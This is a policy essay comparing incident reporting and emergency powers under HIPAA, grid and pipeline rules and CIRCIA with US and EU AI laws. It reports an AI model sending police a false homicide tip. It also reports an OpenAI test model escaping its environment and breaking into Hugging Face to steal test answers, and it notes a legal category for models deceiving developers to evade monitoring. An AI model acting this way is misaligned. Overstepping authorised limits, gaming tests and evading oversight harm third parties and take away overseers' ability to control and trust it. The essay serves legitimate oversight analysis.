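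Suppose a patient learns that a hospital clerk who lives next door has looked up her test results. She can complain to OCR on paper, by email or through its website, without a lawyer. A friend or a hospital employee who knew about it could file the complaint instead. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so a complaint is the only step she can take under the Act.

She has 180 days to complain from when she knew, or should have known, what the clerk did, though OCR can accept a late complaint if she has a good reason. OCR first checks whether HIPAA covers the organisation and whether the alleged conduct would break its rules. If either answer is no, it closes the case. If the problem looks simple, OCR may give the hospital advice, which it calls technical assistance, instead of investigating.

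In an investigation, OCR can interview staff, visit the hospital and demand documents. If it finds a violation, it usually asks the hospital to correct the problem voluntarily. In more serious cases, including wilful neglect, it negotiates a settlement. If the talks fail, it can impose a penalty, and the hospital can then ask for a hearing.

Very few complaints get that far. In 2024 OCR received 30,256 new complaints and resolved 28,228, including some filed in earlier years, according to HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*.

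| How OCR resolved complaints in 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed after an initial review | 17,466 | 62% |
| Gave technical assistance instead of investigating | 9,392 | 33% |
| Investigated and found too little evidence of a violation | 704 | 2.5% |
| Investigated and required corrective action | 663 | 2.3% |
| Investigated and gave technical assistance | 3 | Less than 0.1% |

Only nine complaints, about one in 3,100, led to a settlement or penalty, and the payments came to $1.18 million. OCR collected much more from compliance reviews, the investigations it opens without a complaint, often because an organisation has reported a large breach. It completed 797 of these, and 13 ended in payments totalling $8.76 million. A review was about 50 times as likely as a complaint to end in a payment, probably in part because an organisation that reports a breach has already admitted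 that something went wrong.

Complaints are still useful, because OCR obtained corrections in nearly half of the cases it investigated. But the agency had to read more than 28,000 complaints to find those 663 cases. An AI regulator that opens a channel to the public should expect a similar ratio, since anyone who uses a chatbot can complain and most people will write about wrong answers or locked accounts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

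### Breach reports and the public list

Organisations covered by HIPAA must also report their own breaches, unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the data were compromised. A breach is, roughly, any use or disclosure of unencrypted health data that violates the privacy rules.

After discovering a breach of patient data, an organization covered by HIPAA must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must also tell HHS by the same deadline. If more than 500 of them live in one state, it must tell the local news media too. It can report smaller breaches to HHS together, within 60 days of the end of the calendar year.

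The 60 days start when the organisation discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so a hospital can't delay the deadline by never checking its logs.

OCR received reports of 663 large breaches in 2024, according to HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. Paubox, an email security company, says these breaches affected about 243 million people, 79 percent of them in the Change Healthcare attack. Organisations also reported 74,299 smaller breaches, which affected 340,618 people, an average of fewer than five per breach.

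The HITECH Act requires HHS to list every large breach on its website, with the organisation's name and the number of people affected. Hospital managers call the list the "wall of shame" and have argued for years about whether it does any good.

Defenders of the public list of breaches say that managers will pay for security to stay off it. The list also gives patients, journalists and researchers information that organisations would rather keep private. Thaw's interviews with security chiefs support the claim about managers to some extent, but the notification laws the chiefs described also required letters to every victim, which may explain some of the effect.

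Critics object that the list shows the size of a breach but not how careless the organisation was. A well-defended hospital breached by a skilled attacker appears beside one that left a server open. In an emergency, patients go to the nearest hospital whatever the list shows. The number of entries also weakens the list's effect, because nearly two are added each day and most get little attention outside the trade press.

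This last objection would not apply to AI, because a list of serious incidents at a handful of famous companies would be short and every new entry would make the news. Shame would probably work better on developers than on hospitals, but developers would also have a stronger reason to classify incidents as minor.

### Deadlines on the grid and in pipelines

A member of the public can report a suspected violation to NERC, but hardly anyone outside a utility could know that an intruder had entered a substation's network, so grid regulators rely on utilities to report intrusions. Under the reporting standard, CIP-008, a utility must report an incident within one hour of deciding that it qualifies. The report goes to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and to an information-sharing centre that NERC runs for the industry. If someone only tried to get into an important system,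 the utility has until the end of the next day.

FERC ordered the duty to report attempts in 2018. Until then, a utility had to report an incident only if it had compromised or disrupted a task needed to keep the grid reliable. NERC counted no reportable cyber incidents in 2015 or 2016, although utilities reported four suspected or actual cyberattacks to the Department of Energy in 2016 on a separate form. FERC concluded that the threshold kept the reports from showing the threat, and it told NERC to include attempts. The revised standard took effect in January 2021.

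Pipeline operators that TSA has designated as critical must report to CISA within 24 hours of identifying an incident. TSA set the limit at 12 hours in its first directive after the Colonial attack and relaxed it a year later. TSA defines incidents broadly to include unauthorised access, malicious software and events that could disrupt operations, even if the operator is still investigating whether an attack took place.

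Both regimes balance accuracy against speed. A utility that reports within an hour will get some details wrong, but its neighbours may need the warning immediately. HIPAA's 60-day limit gives a hospital time to work out whose records it lost, and a patient whose records are already on the internet gains less from an extra day's notice than a neighbouring utility would.

### CIRCIA and the problem of several reports

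The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) was supposed to give the government a single view of attacks across all sectors. Companies will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that a final rule was due within two months. According to Paubox, CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still there on 10 November. Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its incident reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' methods.

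A new duty can add to the confusion it was meant to reduce. Suppose criminals attack a company that owns both power lines and a critical gas pipeline.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Grid standard CIP-008 | NERC's information-sharing centre and CISA | One hour after the company decides the incident is reportable |
| Department of Energy emergency form | Department of Energy | One hour for the most serious events |
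| TSA pipeline directive | CISA | 24 hours after the company identifies the incident |
| CIRCIA, once in force | CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident occurred |

Each of the four rules defines an incident differently, so the company's lawyers may spend the first day deciding which ones apply while its engineers are still trying to get the attackers out.

Congress exempted companies from reporting under CIRCIA if they already give substantially similar information to another federal agency in a similar timeframe and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials had paid "a lot of attention" to making the rule fit existing requirements. Whether it does will depend largely on how many agencies sign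 such agreements.

CIRCIA also bars governments from bringing an enforcement action based on information they obtained solely from a company's report. This gives a company that fears a fine less reason to delay reporting to CISA while it consults its lawyers.

AI developers will soon have the same trouble with overlapping rules. From January 2027, a single incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and to CISA once its rule is in force. The states could avoid most of the duplication by agreeing on one form and accepting copies of it.

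### Who would complain about an AI developer?

HIPAA's complaint system depends on patients knowing or suspecting that someone mishandled their records. The patient in the example knew the clerk, the hospital and roughly what had happened. People whom an AI model puts at risk usually know none of this. If a developer skips testing whether its model helps with biological weapons, nobody outside the company can tell, and no individual has lost anything yet.

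| Possible source | What they can see | What may stop them from reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and contractors | Internal tests, ignored warnings, incidents that the company kept quiet | Fear of dismissal, confidentiality agreements, shares in the company |
| Outside researchers | Flaws in released models, and gaps between a company's promises and its published results | No access to unreleased models; terms of use that forbid some tests |
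| Users | Their own conversations and what an agent did on their behalf | Can't tell a one-off error from a pattern |
| Affected third parties | The damage | May not know that an AI was involved, or whose it was |

Employees are the most valuable source because they are often the only people who know about a problem before it causes harm, so reports from a public web form can't replace theirs. Researchers are better at catching broken promises. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it, and the two disagreed about what the framework's wording meant. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its report on the model.

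Users will send the most complaints but the fewest about severe risk. Still, a few hundred similar reports about one model can show a pattern that no single user could see. OCR already combines complaints with the same allegation against the same organisation, because several of them suggest an organisation-wide problem rather than one employee's carelessness.

### Reporting duties in the AI laws

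SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law lists four types of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
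2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Three of the four types require actual harm, and legislators chose this. The California Assembly (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that amendments had narrowed some of the types to cases of actual harm. As a result, if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. The grid standards had much the same defect before 2018.

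The public can also report incidents, through a confidential web portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the requirements reproduced in the legal database CounselStack. A developer can supply all of this, but a member of the public usually can't supply the last two items. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

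Few people will see the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that they are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) adds that those copies may omit what a company calls a trade secret. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without the companies' names, but there are so few developers that the summary will have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

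New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's text on incidents but gives developers only 72 hours to report to the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

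The Code also requires developers to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report them. This suits AI well, because the developer may not be the first to know about an incident. Under the AI Act, a company that builds products on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Ordinary users have no equivalent right against the developer of a general-purpose model.

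### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

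SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments restricted who qualifies, and the Assembly's analysis noted that the amendments removed contractors. An engineer who maintains a developer's network might be the first to see an agent contacting outside servers, but network maintenance may not count as managing that risk. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, but it helps less than it seems to because SB 53 makes so little dangerous conduct illegal.

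The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law may protect more people than California's AI-specific law. The New York law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants. The AI Office also runs an online tool for anonymous reports.

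Under HIPAA, an employee who believes in good faith that a hospital is breaking the law may show patients' records to an oversight agency or a lawyer, and the disclosure doesn't count as a HIPAA violation by the hospital. None of the American AI laws has a clear equivalent. An AI law could let employees and contractors give a regulator confidential test results or internal messages as evidence. Without such a rule, they have to work out for themselves which documents they can safely hand over.

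### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police system marked the message as spam. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

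None of the AI laws appears to have required a report. Nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive Anthropic, so the tip fits none of SB 53's four types of incident. Haiku 4.5 may also fall below the law's compute threshold. The RAISE Act was not yet in force and probably wouldn't have required a report either. The tip ended up in a spam folder, which is not serious harm under the EU rules. But if detectives had believed it and arrested an innocent person, Anthropic might have had to report a violation of fundamental rights within 15 days of learning of its model's role.

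Shorter deadlines would not have helped, because all these periods start when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it. Even a 72-hour limit would have given Anthropic until October. HIPAA's test would have been more useful, because its clock also starts when the organisation should have known. The deadline would then have depended on whether Anthropic should have noticed in July that a model was filling in forms on a police website. A company that logs its agents' actions would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known.

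The police would have been a poor source of a complaint, because they had only received another odd message, with no sign that an AI had written it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The second incident was much more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off. The model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test (Willison, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). They compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and some of OpenAI's own, and reached five customer datasets.

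Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the model was its own. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That reading is defensible, though the definition is badly drawn. Nobody was injured, which rules out the first and third types of incident, and the damage was far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. The fourth type comes closest. Its exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape.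 But the fourth type also requires deception, and a model that breaks through a barrier has not necessarily deceived anyone.

The table shows what each law would have required. The latest dates count from 21 July, when OpenAI had certainly learned of its role.

| Law | False tip in Philadelphia | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | No report, according to the state. If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had to tell the Office of Emergency Services by 5 August |
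| New York RAISE Act | Not in force; probably no report | Not in force. If the attack had qualified, the Department of Financial Services would have received a report by 24 July |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Almost certainly no report | Probably a report to the AI Office by 26 July, if the duty extends to a model that OpenAI had not released |
| CIRCIA | Not in force; no report | Not in force. Hugging Face, as the victim, might have had 72 hours to tell CISA |

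The EU entry is uncertain because the AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market. The AI Office also could not fine model developers until August, a few weeks after the attack. If the five datasets included Europeans' personal data, EU data protection law may have required Hugging Face itself to tell a regulator within 72 hours.

American officials had to get information by slower means. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and sued on 16 November under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control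 of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, voluntary disclosure covered at most a third of the incidents.

### A better definition and two deadlines

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when an incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, including a serious failure of a developer's controls or a model acting without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack would have had a good chance of qualifying. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also has a 72-hour deadline, and three of its four types of critical safety incident require no harm, according to the forum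 post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

A lower threshold would bring in more trivial reports. HIPAA deals with this by setting one deadline for large breaches and another for small ones, and AI laws could do the same. Suppose a law covered any action a model took outside the environment its developer had authorised, if it affected someone else's systems, property or records. Both incidents would qualify. The developer would have 72 hours to report an action that broke into another organisation's computers or injured someone, and would list the rest in a log every three months.

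In California, developers could submit the log with a report that the state already requires. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Even 80 log entries from one company would take an official only a few days to read. By comparison, OCR received 74,299 reports of small breaches in 2024. The law could protect the log from use in enforcement, as CIRCIA protects reports, so that developers would have less reason to leave things out. That protection should not cover serious incidents or a developer that hid one.

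The developer should also have to tell the victim, as a hospital must tell its patients. SB 53 requires developers to report to the state, but not to the organisation that suffered the damage. Under a victim-notice rule, Anthropic would have had to tell the Philadelphia police as soon as it discovered the tip, even if the state considered it minor.

Finally, the public channel should accept reports from people who don't know which company was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, could not have named OpenAI on 16 July. OCR needs the name of the hospital, and could hardly manage without it because it oversees more than a million organisations. But an AI regulator oversees so few developers that it could send the technical details of an attack to all of them the same day and require each to check its logs.

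## Giving government emergency powers

An official who learns of a serious incident may need to act long before an ordinary rule could take effect. The official might need to order one developer to disconnect a server that night, or all developers to fix the same flaw within a week. Pipeline and grid officials have emergency powers to act this quickly. Some last 15 days at a time, while others have become a substitute for permanent regulation.

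### TSA's power and the Colonial timeline

Congress gave TSA its emergency power in 2001, nearly 20 years before the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The provision, 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2), applies when TSA's administrator decides that a regulation or directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security". The administrator must then issue it without notice or public comment. TSA doesn't need prior approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security, and executive orders that require a cost-benefit analysis don't apply.

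A directive expires after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board's seven members all work for the president. They come from the Departments of Homeland Security, Transportation, Justice, Defense and the Treasury, the intelligence director's office and the National Security Council. The U.S. Code gives the board 30 days to decide. The board took 37 days to decide on the first pipeline directive, according to the dates in DHS's notice, but the directive stayed in force because missing the 30-day deadline doesn't end a directive.

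| Date | Event | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2021 | Colonial discovers the ransomware and shuts its pipeline | 0 |
| 27 May 2021 | TSA issues its first pipeline directive (a later DHS notice gives 26 May) | 20 |
| 3 July 2021 | The board ratifies the first directive | 57 |
| 20 July 2021 | DHS announces the second directive | 74 |
| 17 August 2021 | The board ratifies the second directive | 102 |
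| 21 July 2022 | TSA reissues the second directive, with required outcomes in place of most prescribed measures | 440 |
| 7 November 2024 | TSA publishes a draft of the permanent rule | 1,280 |
| 5 December 2026 | TSA has apparently still not finished the rule | 2,038 |

TSA took 64 times as long to publish a draft rule as to issue its first binding directive. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first directive required much less than the draft rule would. TSA prescribed defences only in its second directive, after 74 days.

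Colonial had restarted its pipeline by 12 May, so even the first directive came too late to help with the shutdown. TSA used its power to make temporary law quickly to try to prevent another attack. A similar power could be useful after an AI incident, but officials trying to stop a thief from moving stolen model weights would have only hours to act and would need a different power.

### When an emergency lasts for years

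TSA has reissued both pipeline directives year after year, most recently in May 2025 as of its summer 2025 list of directives. In January 2026 it was still collecting security plans and test results under the second directive, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. When TSA (2024) announced the draft permanent rule, it said the rule built on the requirements it had imposed by yearly directive since 2021.

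Companies object that renewing emergency directives every year amounts to ordinary regulation without the usual public comment. They have a lot of money at stake. TSA estimated that the permanent rule would cost pipeline, rail and bus operators $2.14 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service, and many of the larger operators already bear much of that cost under the directives.

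The public also finds out late. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024) announced in April 2024 that the board had ratified the previous year's two pipeline directives. TSA had issued the later one almost nine months earlier.

Two railway subsidiaries of the Canadian company CN raised this objection in the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. TSA had first ordered railways to adopt cybersecurity measures of this kind in October 2022 and renewed the order each year, and the subsidiaries challenged the 2024 and 2025 versions. According to the opinion in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*, published by FindLaw, CN argued that an emergency is a definite and unforeseen event, like a fire or a flood, and that a threat that never goes away can't be one.

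ASLRRA and AAR (2024), trade associations for small and large railways, supported CN and argued in their brief that TSA had to point to "something specific" to which it was responding. They added that other agencies, including some within DHS, had regulated cybersecurity through notice and comment. The Coast Guard, for example, is also part of DHS and published a final cybersecurity rule for ships and ports in January 2025.

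TSA replied that the danger was continuous and still growing. Its directives cited intelligence reports on Russia and on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain access to American infrastructure so that hackers could use that access in a future conflict. TSA said it revised the directives as the intelligence changed and intended to replace them with a permanent rule.

The court ruled for TSA on 21 August 2025. It relied mainly on the wording of the statute, which requires the administrator to determine that immediate action is necessary but doesn't require a sudden event. The judges pointed out that other federal emergencies have lasted years. The one declared after the September 2001 attacks is still in force, and one concerning Iran dates from 1979. They also deferred to the executive branch on national security. TSA did not have to weigh costs against benefits, because the relevant clause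 mentions regulations but not directives.

This is a persuasive reading of the statute, but the long-lived emergencies show only that presidents seldom end them, which is CN's complaint. The court was also reassured that the comment period on the draft rule had ended, which it thought "suggests such codification is near". More than 15 months later, TSA does not appear to have finished the rule. The directives may be one reason for the delay, since TSA has little need to hurry while its temporary rules are binding.

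TSA did lose a case about public comment in 2025, but there it had relied on a regulation about amending airports' security programmes. According to *Behind Closed Doors No More*, a briefing by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, the federal appeals court in Washington held in City of Billings v. TSA that the agency could not change airports' security duties without public comment unless a valid exemption applied. The two rulings are consistent because an agency needs a legal basis for skipping public comment, but if Congress has given it a broad emergency power, judges will rarely question how it uses that power.

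Congress therefore has to put the limits in the statute. An AI law could let a temporary rule run for one year and allow a second year only if the agency had published a draft of the permanent rule. After that, the temporary rule would expire even if the agency believed the threat remained.

### Ninety days to protect substations

FERC had no comparable shortcut after the attack on the Metcalf substation in California. On 16 April 2013 gunmen cut communication cables near the site and then shot at its transformers, disabling 17. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Almost 11 months passed before FERC acted. In February 2014 its former chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, described the attack in press interviews, and four senators asked whether the grid was adequately protected, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman.

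On 7 March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to submit a physical security standard within 90 days. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) reports that NERC's Standards Committee waived the normal procedure to shorten the comment and voting periods, and that NERC submitted the standard on 23 May, after 77 days. FERC then took six months to approve it, partly because it sought public comment on the draft. The standard took effect in October 2015, about two and a half years after the attack.

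The standard, CIP-014, requires the owners of large substations to identify which ones could destabilise the grid if an attacker destroyed them. An unaffiliated expert checks the list, and the owners write a security plan for each site on it. The hurried draft was reasonably good, but it covered only substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, a term nobody had defined. FERC ordered NERC to remove or clarify the word, and NERC's board adopted a corrected version in May 2015, less than six months later.

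NERC was much slower the next time. In late 2022 attackers damaged substations in Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. The North Carolina attack left about 42,000 customers without power in cold weather. FERC responded within two weeks, but it asked for a study and set no deadline for a new standard. NERC concluded that utilities were assessing their risks inconsistently. A team began rewriting the standard in November 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of 2024. Ampyx Cyber reports that the team needed four drafts and finished in June 2026.

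FERC approved the result, CIP-014-4, that September, 1,377 days after the North Carolina attack. It improves the risk assessment but does not change which substations the standard covers, and it sets no minimum protection for those left out. A fixed deadline and permission to shorten the procedure clearly helped in 2014, though the two cases aren't strictly comparable. A new standard with broad support may be easier to write than technical revisions to an old one.

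An AI regulator could use the same arrangement for problems that are urgent but will still exist in three months. Congress could let the agency shorten the comment period to, say, 20 days if several developers turned out to share a weakness in how they store model weights. Companies would still have time to warn the agency about mistakes in its proposal.

### Fifteen-day orders on the grid

In December 2015, Congress gave the federal government a faster power to respond to an attack in progress on the grid. Once the president declares a "grid security emergency" in writing, the Secretary of Energy can order, without notice or a hearing, whatever measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the most important parts of the grid. The orders can bind NERC, its regional bodies and any owner, user or operator of those parts.

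The U.S. Code surrounds this power with limits that TSA's lacks:

- The definition lists the events that count: a malicious electronic attack, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm or a direct physical attack. It also requires serious effects on the grid.
- The president must promptly tell Congress about the declaration and the reasons for it.
- An order expires after 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the president makes a new written determination each time.
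- A company that breaks another grid rule because it had to follow the order isn't liable for that, unless it acted with gross negligence. It can also recover substantial costs that it can't pass on through its prices.

A president would have to sign 25 determinations to keep an order in force for a year, while TSA needs only one directive and one vote of the board.

The Energy Department has settled in advance how it would use the power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), officials try to consult the industry first if there is time. A company can ask the Secretary to clarify, reconsider or suspend an order, and it can petition to end the order early by showing that the emergency is over. It can also seek a rehearing and then go to court. No president appears to have declared such an emergency, so nobody knows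 how well the procedure would work in one.

The list of events leaves out accidental failures. A repeat of the 2003 blackout would not count as a grid security emergency, because nobody caused it on purpose. An AI law that copied the list would cover the theft of model weights but not an agent that broke into other companies' systems without being told to.

The Energy Department has an older and looser power that would cover a repeat of 2003. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets it order temporary changes to electricity generation or transmission during a war or other emergency. The department has often used it modestly. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, it let 17 generating units exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*.

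In May 2025 the department used the same section to stop the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing, as Klass and Owen (2026) recount in *The President and the Power Grid*. The 63-year-old plant was due to retire the following week, regulators had found that the grid didn't need it, and its owner had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on replacements. The order cost the owner more than $100 million within months. The department had never issued such an order on its own initiative, but it then issued more for other ageing plants.

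The department said the region was short of electricity, which may yet prove true as data centres use more of it. Klass and Owen see the orders as part of a broader shift of control over the grid from expert agencies to the president. If they are right, a 15-day limit would not have helped the plant's owner, because a president who wants coal plants to stay open would sign 25 determinations a year. Requiring frequent renewal restrains an official only if someone outside the president's control has to agree to it.

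### What an American official could order today

No American statute clearly lets an official order a developer to stop running a model, restrict access to its weights, or fix a dangerous flaw by a deadline. The state AI laws rely mainly on penalties after a violation. After a serious incident, officials would have to use laws written for other purposes.

| Who could act | What they could do | The main limit |
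|---|---|---|
| FBI and federal prosecutors | Get a warrant to search or seize machines in the United States that hold stolen weights | They can investigate a crime but not tell a developer how to run its model |
| State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | Ask a judge for an urgent order against conduct that breaks general law | They must persuade the judge that a violation is likely |
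| Commerce Department | Tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports, probably including model weights | The power covers transfers to foreigners, not most use at home |
| Treasury Department | Freeze a foreign thief's American assets and ban Americans from dealing with the thief | It needs a foreign target and a declared national emergency |
| The president, under the Defense Production Act | Put government contracts ahead of a company's other work | The Act is mainly a way to get goods and services, and Congress has to keep renewing it |
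| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a product | It cannot give the same order to a private company |
| Secretary of Energy, in a grid security emergency | Perhaps order a large data centre to disconnect, as a user of the grid | The order must protect the grid |

Some of these powers work quickly. The Commerce Department restricted Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China by letter in August 2022. In April 2021, the FBI used a warrant to remove hackers' software from hundreds of private email servers without asking the owners. The FBI could perhaps delete a stolen model from an American server in a similar way.

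State governors have emergency powers too. California's emergency law lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that allow the governor to declare a state of emergency, and several leading developers are based there. Nobody has tested whether a governor could use that law to shut down a model.

In practice, an official would probably call the developer and ask for its cooperation. A developer whose model weights have just been stolen will usually want to help. It may be less willing if the official wants it to withdraw its most profitable model while engineers look for the cause of an accident.

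The European Commission has a clearer power under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses can face a fine. But the Commission has to evaluate the model before it can require the developer to reduce a risk, so the power is better suited to dangers that develop over weeks than overnight.

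American proposals vary widely. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down every copy of a model that they controlled, but it gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would keep an advanced model off the market until its developer had taken part in a federal testing programme. That requirement could prevent an emergency but would not help much during one. RAND's proposed regime would let the government suspend a developer's operations.

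The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went furthest in model legislation it published in 2024. The legislation would have let the head of a new federal agency declare an AI emergency and temporarily order developers to stop work on dangerous systems. Someone might need to act within hours in an emergency, but the proposal would also have given one official great power over a whole industry. The government's recent treatment of one developer is a reason to worry about that.

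### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Supply-chain laws let the government exclude a supplier if someone might use its products to sabotage or spy on government systems. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that began over Claude's terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

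In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

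The government's argument has some merit. A military commander who relies on a model has good reason to worry that the company behind it could change or restrict it during an operation. The Pentagon is also free to buy from another company if it dislikes a supplier's terms.

But the same reasoning would make OpenAI and Google supply-chain risks too, since every developer that updates its own model can influence it. The restrictions Anthropic asked for set it apart. A designation also goes further than a decision not to buy, because it can stop other contractors from using the company's products in their government work. Whatever the Pentagon's motive, the designation put heavy pressure on Anthropic during a disagreement about contract terms.

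The courts' disagreement is a warning for anyone drafting an emergency power. One court examined why the government had acted, while the other accepted the government's account of the risk, and a company can't know which approach a judge will take. The Seventh Circuit's deference to TSA suggests that many judges would accept the government's account. If an AI law let an official order "any measure necessary for national security", a developer might have to remove a safeguard the government disliked and then wait months for a court to rule on the order.

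### Legislating now or waiting

TSA could act within 20 days of the Colonial attack because Congress had given it the power two decades earlier. If Congress had started writing a law on the day of the attack, 7 May 2021, pipeline operators would probably not have had new rules until at least the following year. Legislating in advance also gives officials time to prepare. Congress gave the Energy Department 180 days to write its procedures for grid emergencies, so the department could work out whom to consult before an emergency happened.

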